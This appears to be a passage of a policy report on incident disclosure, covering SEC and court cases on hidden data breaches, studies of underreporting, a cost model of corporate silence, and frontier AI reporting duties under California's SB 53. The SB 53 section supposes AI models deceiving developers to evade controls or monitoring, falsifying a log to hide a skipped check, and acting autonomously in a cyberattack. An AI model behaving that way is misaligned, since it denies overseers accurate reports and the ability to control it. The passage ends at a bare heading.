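In December 2014 Russian hackers stole usernames, email addresses, phone numbers and other details from over 500 million Yahoo accounts. The company's security team learned within days that the hackers had taken what it called the "crown jewels", according to the SEC (2018). Senior managers and Yahoo's lawyers also learned of the theft, but the SEC found that the company did not investigate properly or give enough thought to telling investors. For nearly two years Yahoo's reports mentioned only the risk of a breach. It disclosed the theft in 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon.

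Altaba, what remained of Yahoo after that sale, paid $35 million in April 2018 to settle the SEC's charges, or about seven cents per account. Willkie's *SEC Fines Yahoo $35 Million for Failure to Disclose 2014 Data Breach* (2018) calls this the SEC's first case against a public company for inadequate breach disclosures. The SEC alleged negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive investors. It also charged Yahoo with poor disclosure controls. Yahoo had separately agreed to pay shareholders $80 million, according to Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*.

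The SEC said at the time that it does not "second-guess good faith exercises of judgment" about disclosure, as MarketWatch's *SEC fines Altaba $35 million over Yahoo data breach disclosure* reports. This did not protect Yahoo, because it had hardly exercised any judgment. Canada's privacy commissioner criticized MGM for much the same reason.

Pearson, a London-based educational publisher, learned in March 2019 that an intruder had taken millions of rows of student data, along with usernames and scrambled passwords for school staff (Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Brings Cybersecurity Charges Against Issuer*). It notified the affected schools, but its July report to investors still described a data privacy incident only as a risk. Pearson had carried that wording over from earlier reports, according to Willkie's *Multinational educational publishing company reaches $1 million settlement with SEC*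 (2021).

Pearson could not defend describing a theft as a possibility when it knew the theft had happened, although it could have defended telling schools and not investors, since the two groups need different information. It also told the media that the stolen data "may" include birth dates and email addresses when it knew the data included them. Pearson claimed to have "strict protections", but had taken six months to fix the critical flaw after learning of it, according to Fox Business' *Pearson to pay $1M to settle charges it misled investors, SEC says*.

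The SEC brought all three charges against Pearson. It found that Pearson's disclosure controls lacked procedures to ensure that the people deciding on disclosure learned certain facts about the breach. Pearson paid $1 million in August 2021 without admitting or denying the findings (SEC (2021)).

### Four victims of the SolarWinds attack

Hackers working for the Russian state hid malicious code in Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing computer networks, and used it to break into some of the company's customers. The SEC then examined what affected listed companies had told their investors. In October 2024 it settled with four technology companies. Three had learned of the intrusions in 2020 and the fourth, Mimecast, in 2021.

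The table is based on the SEC's announcement, as reproduced in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024). *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures* (Paganini, 2024) also reports the penalties.

| Company | What it told investors | What it knew | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Cyber risks were hypothetical | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
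| Check Point | Generic warnings about intrusions | Hackers had entered its systems | $995,000 |
| Avaya | Hackers had read a "limited number" of emails | They had also opened at least 145 shared files | $1 million |
| Mimecast | Hackers had got in, with some details | What kind of code they took, and how many encrypted credentials they accessed | $990,000 |

The SEC charged all four companies with negligence, but only Unisys with poor disclosure controls. It argued that the intrusions mattered to investors because the companies sold technology to large businesses and governments, and could lose customers if news of a breach got out (Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures*).

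Commissioners Peirce and Uyeda, who had also voted against Item 1.05, dissented. They accused their colleagues of using hindsight to second-guess what the companies had disclosed. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, they also criticised the SEC for relying on immaterial details and making policy through penalties.

Their objection is strongest for Avaya and Mimecast. Investors already knew that hackers had broken into both companies, and learning about 145 more files probably wouldn't have changed many people's view of Avaya. The objection is weaker for Unisys, which knew at the time that two intrusions had already happened, though hindsight could still have influenced the SEC's view of how much they mattered. No court examined either question, because all four companies settled.

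The penalties may also have discouraged partial disclosure, since companies could conclude from them that it is no safer than silence. Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed their intrusions, yet they paid almost the same as Check Point, which had offered only generic warnings.

### Google's memo about Google+

The most detailed court ruling on a hidden security problem came from a lawsuit by Google's shareholders. The account below relies mainly on the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Ikuta, 2021). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was deciding only whether the lawsuit could proceed, so it assumed the shareholders' allegations were true.

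In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in Google+, its social network. For three years, the flaw had let outside developers collect profile details that users had marked private, including email addresses, birth dates and relationship status. Google kept access logs for only two weeks, which covered less than 2% of that time. It estimated that the flaw had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of users, but could not find out how many developers had misused it. Investigators found other weaknesses that made further exposures "virtually inevitable".

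That same month, news broke that the research firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly harvested data from Facebook users. Facebook's shares fell 13% and Congress planned hearings. Around April, Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo about the Google+ problems. They warned that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest" and put Google in the spotlight alongside Facebook, or even in its place. They also said it would "almost guarantee" that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress.

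Pichai and other senior executives read the memo, and Pichai approved a plan to keep the problems secret. He and Larry Page, who ran Google's parent company, Alphabet, also decided to close Google+ to consumers, although it had 395 million monthly users.

On 23 April Alphabet filed a quarterly report stating that there had been "no material changes" to its risk factors, the dangers to its business listed in its last annual report. One of these was that privacy concerns could damage its reputation and results. Alphabet repeated the statement in July. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the memo on 8 October, and Google confirmed the problem the same day. Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days. About 70% of that fall came on the third day, when the whole US market dropped sharply, so the news may explain only part of the decline.

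A Rhode Island state pension fund sued three days after the story appeared. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in June 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the two quarterly reports. It rejected Alphabet's main arguments:

- Alphabet said that it had fixed the flaw before filing the reports. The court replied that the repair did not undo three years of exposure, and that the memo also described other weaknesses.
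- Alphabet said that the flaw had exposed no financial or medical data and had harmed no user. The court held that an incident can be material without either, especially at a company whose business depends on people trusting it with their data.
- Alphabet pointed out that its financial results had improved. The court did not think that an incident must have an immediate financial effect to matter to investors.

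The memo supported the shareholders' claim that the flaw was material, because Google's own staff had predicted serious consequences if it became public. It also helped them show that Alphabet had misled them deliberately or recklessly, which shareholders suing for fraud must show but the SEC did not have to in the Yahoo case. The court inferred that Pichai had told Page about the problems, and found it implausible that Alphabet had merely been careless.

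The court upheld the dismissal of claims about ten other statements. Pichai had said that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program", which the judges considered too vague to mislead anyone. On two earnings calls, an executive had referred investors to the same list of risks, but the judges did not find this misleading because he had not said that nothing had changed. The only claims about Alphabet's statements that survived concerned its specific assurance, given twice, that nothing had changed.

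After failing to overturn the ruling at the Supreme Court, Alphabet agreed in February 2024 to pay shareholders $350 million. This was apparently the largest securities class action settlement over privacy or cybersecurity, according to The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Google+ User Data Privacy-Related Securities Suit Settles for $350 Million* (2024). A judge approved the settlement that September, as Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved* (2024) reports. Google admitted no wrongdoing, and no trial decided whether the flaw was material.

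A separate class action for Google+ users recovered $7.5 million, according to *Alphabet*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Robbins Geller. The shareholders received about 47 times as much as the users whose data Google had exposed. The two settlements compensate for different losses, but the gap suggests that a large listed company that hides a flaw may face a greater risk from its investors than from its users.

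### SolarWinds goes to court

In October 2023, a year before it settled with the four technology companies, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. The SEC's earlier cyber cases had relied mostly on negligence and disclosure controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* (2025). This time it alleged deliberate or reckless fraud. SolarWinds initially refused to settle, so a judge had to rule on all three charges.

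During 2020, two customers told SolarWinds about suspicious activity involving Orion, but its staff could not find the cause. In December a third customer, the security firm FireEye, found the malicious code. SolarWinds disclosed the attack to investors two days later. The SEC objected that the disclosure left out the two earlier warnings and said only that the code "could" let attackers in, when attackers had already used it.

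Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found the SEC's criticism of the incident report speculative and based on hindsight, according to A&O Shearman's *Judge Dismisses Most Of SEC’s Suit Against An IT Management Software Company*. SolarWinds had written the report early in its investigation, and the report as a whole made clear that the attack was serious. This is a sensible way to judge early reports, because companies would have a strong reason to wait if they could face a fraud case over every detail missing from a report written in two days.

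The judge also rejected the charge that SolarWinds had presented a known danger as hypothetical. The company's risk factors already contained stark warnings about cyberattacks, and he did not think it had to rewrite them after two incidents it did not yet understand. Alphabet's position was different because its executives allegedly had a memo explaining the problem.

SolarWinds's disclosure controls included a procedure for ranking incidents by severity and passing the serious ones to executives. Its staff had ranked the two earlier incidents too low. Engelmayer held that such mistakes do not prove the procedure itself was deficient. He also rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity breaks the rules on internal accounting controls, because he read those rules as covering financial accounting.

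The SEC's main remaining claim was that a statement on SolarWinds' website about its passwords and access controls was false. The claim concerned SolarWinds' security before the attack and had little to do with how the company reported the attack.

The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. In November the SEC dropped the case permanently. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), the only condition was that SolarWinds and Brown give up any claims against the government over the lawsuit. By then Peirce and Uyeda belonged to the SEC's majority. In its notice of dismissal, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC described the decision as discretionary and not necessarily a guide to its position on other cases. Engelmayer's ruling still stands, but other courts do not have to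 follow it.

### Which charges hold up?

Only the charge of poor disclosure controls avoids the question of materiality.

| Charge | Must the challenger show materiality? | What courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a known event hypothetical | Yes | Allowed against Alphabet, dismissed against SolarWinds |
| Playing down an event | Yes, for the missing detail | Dismissed against SolarWinds |
| Poor disclosure controls | No | Dismissed against SolarWinds |

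Challengers succeed in court most often when they allege that a company described a known event as hypothetical, but they need evidence of what the company knew when it made the statement. Courts also disagree about how broadly this argument applies. In 2015, one appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that warnings about future harm generally do not mislead investors about the present. Another, the Ninth Circuit, declined to follow that decision. A company can also defeat the allegation fairly easily by stating in its risk factors that it has already had breaches, though that may tell investors very little.

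Proving that a company played down an incident is harder, because the challenger must show that the missing detail would have mattered to investors who already knew about the incident. The case is much stronger if the company said something it knew was false, as the SEC alleged Pearson did.

The SEC can prove a failure of disclosure controls without showing that a particular incident was material or that anyone lied. It relies on a rule that companies must have procedures for giving management timely access to information the company may need to disclose. The SolarWinds ruling limits this charge to companies whose procedures are missing or badly designed, so a company with a reasonable procedure can misjudge an incident without breaking the rule. Similarly, the Australian court in the Clinical Labs case penalised the company for investigating poorly, not for reaching the wrong conclusion.

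This charge also gives companies better incentives. In a fraud case, a frank internal memo can be the best evidence against the company that wrote it, so companies may be safer writing less down. Industry leaders feared that the SolarWinds case would discourage security officers from documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. A company can also run its inquiry through lawyers. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* says that legal privilege nearly always protects a company's analysis of materiality, so the company can usually keep it confidential. A duty to pass incidents up to management instead encourages companies to put their procedures in writing, because a company that cannot produce a written procedure will struggle to show that it had one. An AI incident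 law could include such a duty whatever threshold it uses for reporting.

The drawback is that only the SEC can bring this charge, whereas shareholders can sue for fraud even if the SEC doesn't act. SEC cases against public companies fell significantly in its 2025 financial year, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2025). Shareholders tend to sue only after bad news becomes public and the share price falls, so a company that keeps an incident secret may never face a challenge. In the Google+ case, they sued three days after a newspaper story.

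## How much goes unreported, and why?

Researchers can study only the incidents that came to light, so every estimate of what firms leave unreported depends on a guess about how the rest differ. The Google+ flaw, for example, would not appear in any count of hidden incidents if a newspaper had not reported it.

They have four main ways of doing this:

- collecting incidents that firms kept quiet and outsiders later exposed;
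- asking firms in surveys what they experienced and whom they told;
- comparing separate lists of incidents and using the overlap to estimate how many are on none of them;
- counting reports before and after a change in the law.

Figures on unreported incidents often combine incidents that firms had a duty to report with incidents that no duty covered. Better enforcement can only reduce underreporting, meaning a firm's failure to report an incident when it has a duty to. Incidents that no duty covers will be reported only if firms volunteer them or legislators widen the law.

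### The attacks that 47 silences hid

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examined 276 attacks between 2010 and 2015 on 156 companies listed in the United States. It sorted the attacks by how investors found out about them and measured how each company's share price then moved relative to the market.

| Group | How investors found out | Attacks | Average price change over 30 trading days |
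|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | The company announced the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time | 143 | −0.72% |
| Withheld | Outsiders exposed the attack after the company had known for at least two days | 47 | −3.56% |
| Immaterial | Outsiders exposed the attack, and the company called it immaterial or ignored the reports | 86 | +0.95% |

Share prices fell about five times as far after withheld attacks as after disclosed ones. Two other measures also suggest that withheld attacks were more serious, though the evidence is weaker. Withheld attacks averaged 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, against 4.32 for disclosed ones. They also cost companies more relative to their market value (1.8% against 0.6%), but only 32 companies across both groups published a damage figure. Amir and his co-authors conclude that companies disclose mild attacks and hide serious ones, which is the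 opposite of what a materiality threshold is meant to achieve.

This conclusion depends heavily on excluding the third group, the attacks that companies called immaterial. Outsiders exposed all 133 attacks in the withheld and immaterial groups, and the average fall after these attacks was 0.64%, slightly less than after disclosed attacks. There is a good legal reason to exclude the immaterial group, since companies had to disclose only material attacks, and investors seem to have agreed that these ones didn't matter. But the disclosed group may also contain many minor attacks, which were not excluded. The study is good evidence that companies sometimes hide serious attacks, but weaker evidence that the attacks they hide are typically worse than the ones they announce.

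### What the 40% figure means

The study's best-known finding is that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has occurred. The study does not estimate the share of attacks that companies disclose, though the 40% figure is easy to misread that way.

The figure comes from a model that the accounting researcher Ronald Dye published in 1985. Investors can't see attacks, but they know some silent companies are hiding one. So they mark down the shares of every silent company by the chance that it is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average hidden loss. If the chance is 10% and the average loss is 4%, the markdown is 0.4%. A manager then does better by disclosing an attack only if disclosure would cost less than 0.4%.

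The largest loss that managers will disclose therefore equals the markdown. Dividing that loss by the average hidden loss, for which Amir and colleagues use 3.56%, gives investors' estimate of the chance. They can't observe the largest disclosed loss, so they assume that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that maximum. This makes the maximum twice the average of 0.72%, or 1.44%, and dividing it by 3.56% gives 40%.

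Several steps in this calculation are weak:

- The 0.72% fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true figure for disclosed attacks could be close to nothing.
- Losses may not be spread evenly. Without that assumption the study puts the minimum at 20%, but this also relies on the 0.72%.
- The 3.56% fall may include investors' anger at the concealment as well as the damage from the attack, which would make 40% too low. Using the companies' own damage figures gives 69%.
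- Dye's model assumes that outsiders never discover what managers hide, whereas the study could include only attacks that outsiders did discover.

It is also hard to believe that investors often see a 40% chance that a particular company is hiding an attack, and according to the study, they usually have little reason to suspect one. The general idea that managers have less reason to stay silent when silence already looks suspicious is more convincing than the 40% figure, and companies that more analysts followed were indeed more likely to disclose.

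### Three lists of Dutch ransomware attacks

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) matched three lists of attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022: police reports, the clients of a leading incident response firm, and the websites where attackers publish data stolen from victims who don't pay. Together, the lists contained 477 different attacks.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many attacks are on none of them. The response firm's list and the leak sites together contained 27 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees, and the police knew about 18 of these, or two-thirds. The police also knew about 30 attacks on neither of the other lists. If they knew about two-thirds of all the attacks missing from those lists, they missed 15. Adding these to the 57 attacks on at least one list gives a total of 72.

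That calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a company's chance of being on another, but companies that hired the response firm were also more likely to go to the police. The study's preferred model allows for this and produces a figure of 81 for large companies.

The study treats the 81 as attacks that were on no list and adds the 57 known ones for a total of 138. This seems to be a mistake. Applying the model to the study's own counts gives 81 as the total, with the 57 already included, so the estimate of attacks on no list falls from 81 to 24. The study seems to make the same mistake for medium-sized companies.

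| | Large companies | Medium companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on at least one list | 57 | 88 |
| Attacks known to the police | 48 | 75 |
| Total in the study | 138 | 219 |
| Total implied by the study's counts | 81 | 131 |
| Police share of the study's total | 35% | 34% |
| Police share of the implied total | 59% | 57% |

According to the study's abstract, companies reported about 41% of attacks on large companies to the police, but that figure includes attacks that appear on any of the three lists. The estimate for small companies is too uncertain to use.

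Statistics Netherlands surveys about 20,000 companies and 22,000 self-employed people each year. Meurs and colleagues report that, among companies in this survey that had suffered ransomware in 2021 or 2022, 48% of large ones, 43% of medium-sized ones and 25% of small ones said they had told the police. These figures fall between the two sets of percentages in the table. But the survey also implies roughly 160 attacks on large companies in those two years alone, more than either total for all four years. It may have included failed attempts, or companies affected by an attack on a supplier. A reasonable guess is that about half of large Dutch victims go to the police.

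Victims are less likely to report a crime when it is less serious. Only 3% to 5% of victims of Deadbolt, a type of ransomware that mainly hit individuals and small businesses, went to the police.

### More reports under almost the same duty

Report counts from before and after a legal change are easier to get. The Dutch data protection authority received 20,881 breach reports in 2018, according to IAPP (2019), a professional association for privacy specialists. About 15,000 of them arrived after the GDPR took effect on 25 May, or about 68 a day, compared with 41 a day earlier in the year.

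Dutch firms had been under a similar duty since January 2016, so newly covered incidents probably explain only part of the rise. The GDPR's much larger fines, and the publicity around them, may have persuaded firms to report breaches they were already required to report. But the Netherlands also hosts many international headquarters, some of which may have started reporting breaches that happened in other countries.

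The timing of a count can also distort it. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes a study of attorney-general databases in eight American states, which found that firms take longer to report larger breaches. A count made soon after a new law takes effect will therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

### How much of this silence broke a duty?

Much of the non-reporting in these studies may have been lawful. A Dutch company generally has no duty to tell the police when it is the victim of a crime. If the attackers reached personal data, the company probably had to tell the data protection authority, but the ransomware study did not check whether companies had done so.

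It is less clear whether companies broke the law by withholding the 47 American attacks, because the attacks came before Item 1.05 took effect. Some of the companies may have broken state laws by failing to notify customers. Others may have hidden attacks that mattered to investors but involved no personal data, so breach notification laws didn't apply.

Comparisons with the total number of attacks are even less informative. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary by the researchers behind the share price study, compares about 300 attacks disclosed by public companies with more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector. But most private companies have no public investors to inform, so an undisclosed breach at one of them is not underreporting under securities law.

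The sixfold rise in Canadian reports after November 2018 likewise mainly reflects incidents that no federal duty had covered before. The closest thing to a measure of underreporting in the strict sense is the Canadian commissioner's rough figure of one in five for telecommunications companies, which leaves out breaches that nobody recorded.

### When does silence pay?

A simple model with invented numbers helps explain why a firm might stay silent. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a firm $5 million in legal fees, customer support and lost business. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless someone discovers the incident and a court or regulator decides the silence was unlawful. In that case it pays a $20 million penalty.

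If the firm is certain that it has a duty to report, the expected cost of not reporting is $20 million multiplied by the chance of discovery. This equals the $5 million cost of reporting when the chance is 25%, and is less when the chance is lower.

Now suppose the threshold is vague, and the firm's lawyers think there is only a 40% chance that a court would find a duty to report. The expected penalty after discovery falls from $20 million to $8 million, and staying silent is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 62.5%.

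| Chance that the duty applies | Silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below | Penalty needed to bring that back to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | $20 million |
| 40% | 62.5% | $50 million |
| 25% | 100% | $80 million |

A vague threshold thus works like a discount on the penalty, however large the penalty is. At 25%, the firm gains nothing by reporting even if discovery is certain. Legislators could raise the penalty, but courts may be reluctant to impose $80 million on a firm that misread an unclear law. Vagueness would then reduce both the penalty and the chance of paying it.

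Vague thresholds can also lead to over-reporting. If the chance of discovery is 80%, silence costs the firm in the example an expected $6.4 million, so it reports an incident that it thinks the law probably doesn't cover. This may be one cause of the over-notification that European regulators complain about. A vague threshold gives firms a reason to decide what to report by how likely an incident is to be discovered, even if the legal test is how harmful it is.

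The real chance of discovery may be well below the levels in the table. Amir and colleagues compared the breaches they could identify with totals from Verizon. They found that about 38% of breaches in the information industry were publicly known, roughly eight times the average across industries, which implies an average of about 5%. That figure is very rough, because the totals include private firms that may have had no duty to tell anyone. But at a 5% chance of discovery, staying silent would be cheaper in the example even for a firm that was certain it had a duty to notify.

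There is some direct evidence that clear duties help. Companies incorporated in states that required reports of certain breaches to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. But the 11.8% represents only six attacks, and state breach laws usually depend on where the affected people live, not where the company is incorporated. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more likely to trade on their knowledge of an undisclosed attack when the state's reporting threshold left more to their discretion than when the law clearly required them to report it.

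### What the model leaves out

Exposure of a withheld attack can hurt a company even if nobody fines it. In the 38 cases where companies published a damage figure, share prices fell by about 2.3 percentage points over the first few days after outsiders exposed a withheld attack, on top of the effect of the damage itself. A fall of that size would take $230 million off the value of a $10 billion company, more than ten times a $20 million penalty. However, the extra fall could plausibly be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers tried to correct for differences between companies that disclose attacks and companies that don't.

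Reporting can also cost a company much more than the paperwork. Companies that stay silent usually say that the attack was immaterial, but the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary suggests that the real reason may be fear of litigation, because lawsuits follow almost every disclosure. If so, companies may stay silent because reporting makes a possible legal cost almost certain.

The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide have their own interests. Counting only attacks in the disclosed and withheld groups, companies whose top executives held relatively large amounts of stock and options withheld 33% of the attacks they suffered, while other companies withheld 23%. Personal liability has the opposite effect, since an executive who faces prosecution may report an incident that the firm would prefer to hide.

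Some firms never make this calculation. Their front-line staff may not recognise an incident, or a lawyer may misapply the threshold in good faith. Because these firms never decided to withhold a report, a higher penalty can't deter that decision, though it may encourage them to take more care.

### Uber's bug bounty

Uber chose not to report its 2016 breach, which Alberta's commissioner later ruled on. The account below comes mainly from the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), which upheld the conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer at the time of the breach.

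The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach in which a hacker found a login key in publicly visible code and used it to download drivers' data. Sullivan joined Uber in 2015, gave the FTC a presentation on the company's security, and testified about its use of encryption.

In October 2016, hackers found access keys in Uber's private code and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025). Sullivan's team recognised that news of the breach would "play very badly" given what Uber had told the FTC.

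Uber ran a bug bounty programme, which paid outside researchers for finding and disclosing security flaws. Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research under this programme and did not mention that they had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000, and they agreed to delete the data.

Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement. He did not tell the company's general counsel, though he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had taken no data. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC then replaced its proposed settlement with one that gave Uber more reporting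 duties.

The agreement lowered two of the model's probabilities. It made discovery less likely by binding the hackers to secrecy, and it meant that Uber could say there had been no breach to report if anyone discovered the payment.

### Why the new label failed in court

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025).

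On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access retroactively, so there was no felony to conceal. The court held that the hackers needed permission at the time they got in. It added that if companies could grant permission afterwards, hackers could steal data and then demand immunity as part of the ransom. Sullivan also said he had believed the agreement made the hack lawful. The court answered that an agreement meant to make it lawful would have described the incident accurately, and that he was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" a year later.

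He also argued that the jury should have been told to consider whether he personally had a duty to inform the FTC. The Ninth Circuit did not settle whether someone without such a duty can obstruct an investigation by staying silent. Nobody disputed that Uber had a duty, and the judges were sure that any jury that found he had withheld information to influence the investigation would also have found that he caused Uber to breach that duty. The court refused a rehearing in November 2025, and the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that it declined to hear the case on 29 June.

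The conviction is a narrow warning, because neither charge was for failing to notify drivers or customers. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation already under way, and the misprision charge on a felony by the hackers. An executive who hid a harmful accident when no investigation was pending and no criminal was involved would probably not have committed either crime. Many AI incidents could be of that kind, because a model that behaves dangerously by itself is not a person committing a felony.

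### Relabelling and honest misjudgment

Sullivan changed the information that other people would use to judge the incident, whereas Sentara, the hospital group that reported 8 patients instead of 577, misread the rule. Sentara defended its reading openly to HHS, which could then disagree. Uber's agreement left out the download, the one fact that made the hack a data breach, so anyone who relied on it would have reached the wrong answer however carefully they applied the law.

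False records and contradictory accounts are fairly good evidence of bad faith. It is much harder to judge a firm that describes an incident accurately, sees a 40% chance that it must report, and decides that it need not. The firm may sincerely believe its reading of the law, but that reading also saves it $5 million. If it resolves every doubt in its own favour, it can leave many serious incidents unreported without anyone there behaving as Sullivan did.

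## What must frontier AI developers report today?

Developers of the most capable AI models must already report certain incidents in California and the European Union. They must also do so in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. All these laws rely on self-assessment. The three state laws share a definition of a reportable incident, and most of it applies only after someone has been hurt or a very large amount of property has been lost. Earlier bills in California and New York would also have covered some events that only showed an increased risk.

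### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Stolen or altered weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
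- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: nobody controls the model any longer, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

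A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

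Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before any harm has occurred. Suppose an AI agent, acting on its own, breaks into a payment company's systems and causes $900 million of damage without injuring anyone. The damage is too small to count as catastrophic harm, and loss of control and theft of weights are reportable only if they result in death or injury. The developer would have to report the attack only if the agent had also deceived the developer. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result.

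The word "foreseeable" creates another gap. If a model causes a billion-dollar loss in a way that nobody expected, its developer could argue that the risk was not foreseeable, so the loss was not legally catastrophic harm. A court might well reject that argument, but the developer would first decide whether to rely on it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers a theft of weights that damages property. The broader wording may be left over from an earlier draft. The reporting duty uses the narrower definition.

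### When does deception count?

A model meets the test only if it deceived its own developer, so an agent that tricks a customer does not meet it. An agent that openly breaks through a control probably does not meet it either. The developer must then decide whether the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but SB 53 does not define how large an increase is material or what baseline to measure it against.

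Suppose a model falsifies a log to hide that it skipped a tedious check. One engineer might see a shortcut that could never hurt anyone, while another might see evidence that the model can hide its actions from the people monitoring it, which would matter a great deal if its work were dangerous. Both readings are reasonable, and the second makes the incident reportable. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) calls this "a judgment a developer cannot make with confidence".

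HHS dropped its harm test for health breaches partly because different organisations would apply it differently. The deception test in California's SB 53 is harder to apply consistently, because developers lack the thousands of earlier cases that hospitals could learn from. SB 53 also doesn't presume that an incident is reportable, so a developer that can't tell whether the risk has increased has a fair argument for not reporting.

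### How reporting works in California

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Both deadlines apply only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If thieves copy a model's weights in January, use them to hurt someone in June, and the developer connects the two in August, the 15 days start in August. If a developer discovers that a model is about to cause a death but has not yet harmed or deceived anyone, then on a literal reading the 24-hour deadline does not apply, because the developer has not discovered a critical safety incident. Other laws might still require the developer to warn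 someone.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Sending more information later is optional. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for developers and the public.

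The public cannot obtain the reports through California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Large frontier developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty if they fail to.

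For a company of that size, $1 million is a small sum. The firm in the earlier example would pay $5 million to deal with the consequences of reporting, so a $1 million penalty would not make reporting cheaper than silence, even if discovery were certain and the duty were clear. The stronger deterrent is likely to be the damage to the company's reputation if someone exposes its silence.

SB 53 does not require developers to keep a record of incidents they decide not to report, as Canada's privacy law does. It has two other features that partly make up for this:

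- Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they must follow it. If a developer's framework promises that staff will pass every suspected case of deception to a review board, and they don't, the Attorney General can seek a penalty without proving that any of those cases was reportable. This resembles the SEC's charge of poor disclosure controls. But a developer can avoid the problem by promising less.
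- Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These could reveal problems that the incident definition leaves out. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the duty covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer that looks less closely has less to send.

### New York and Illinois

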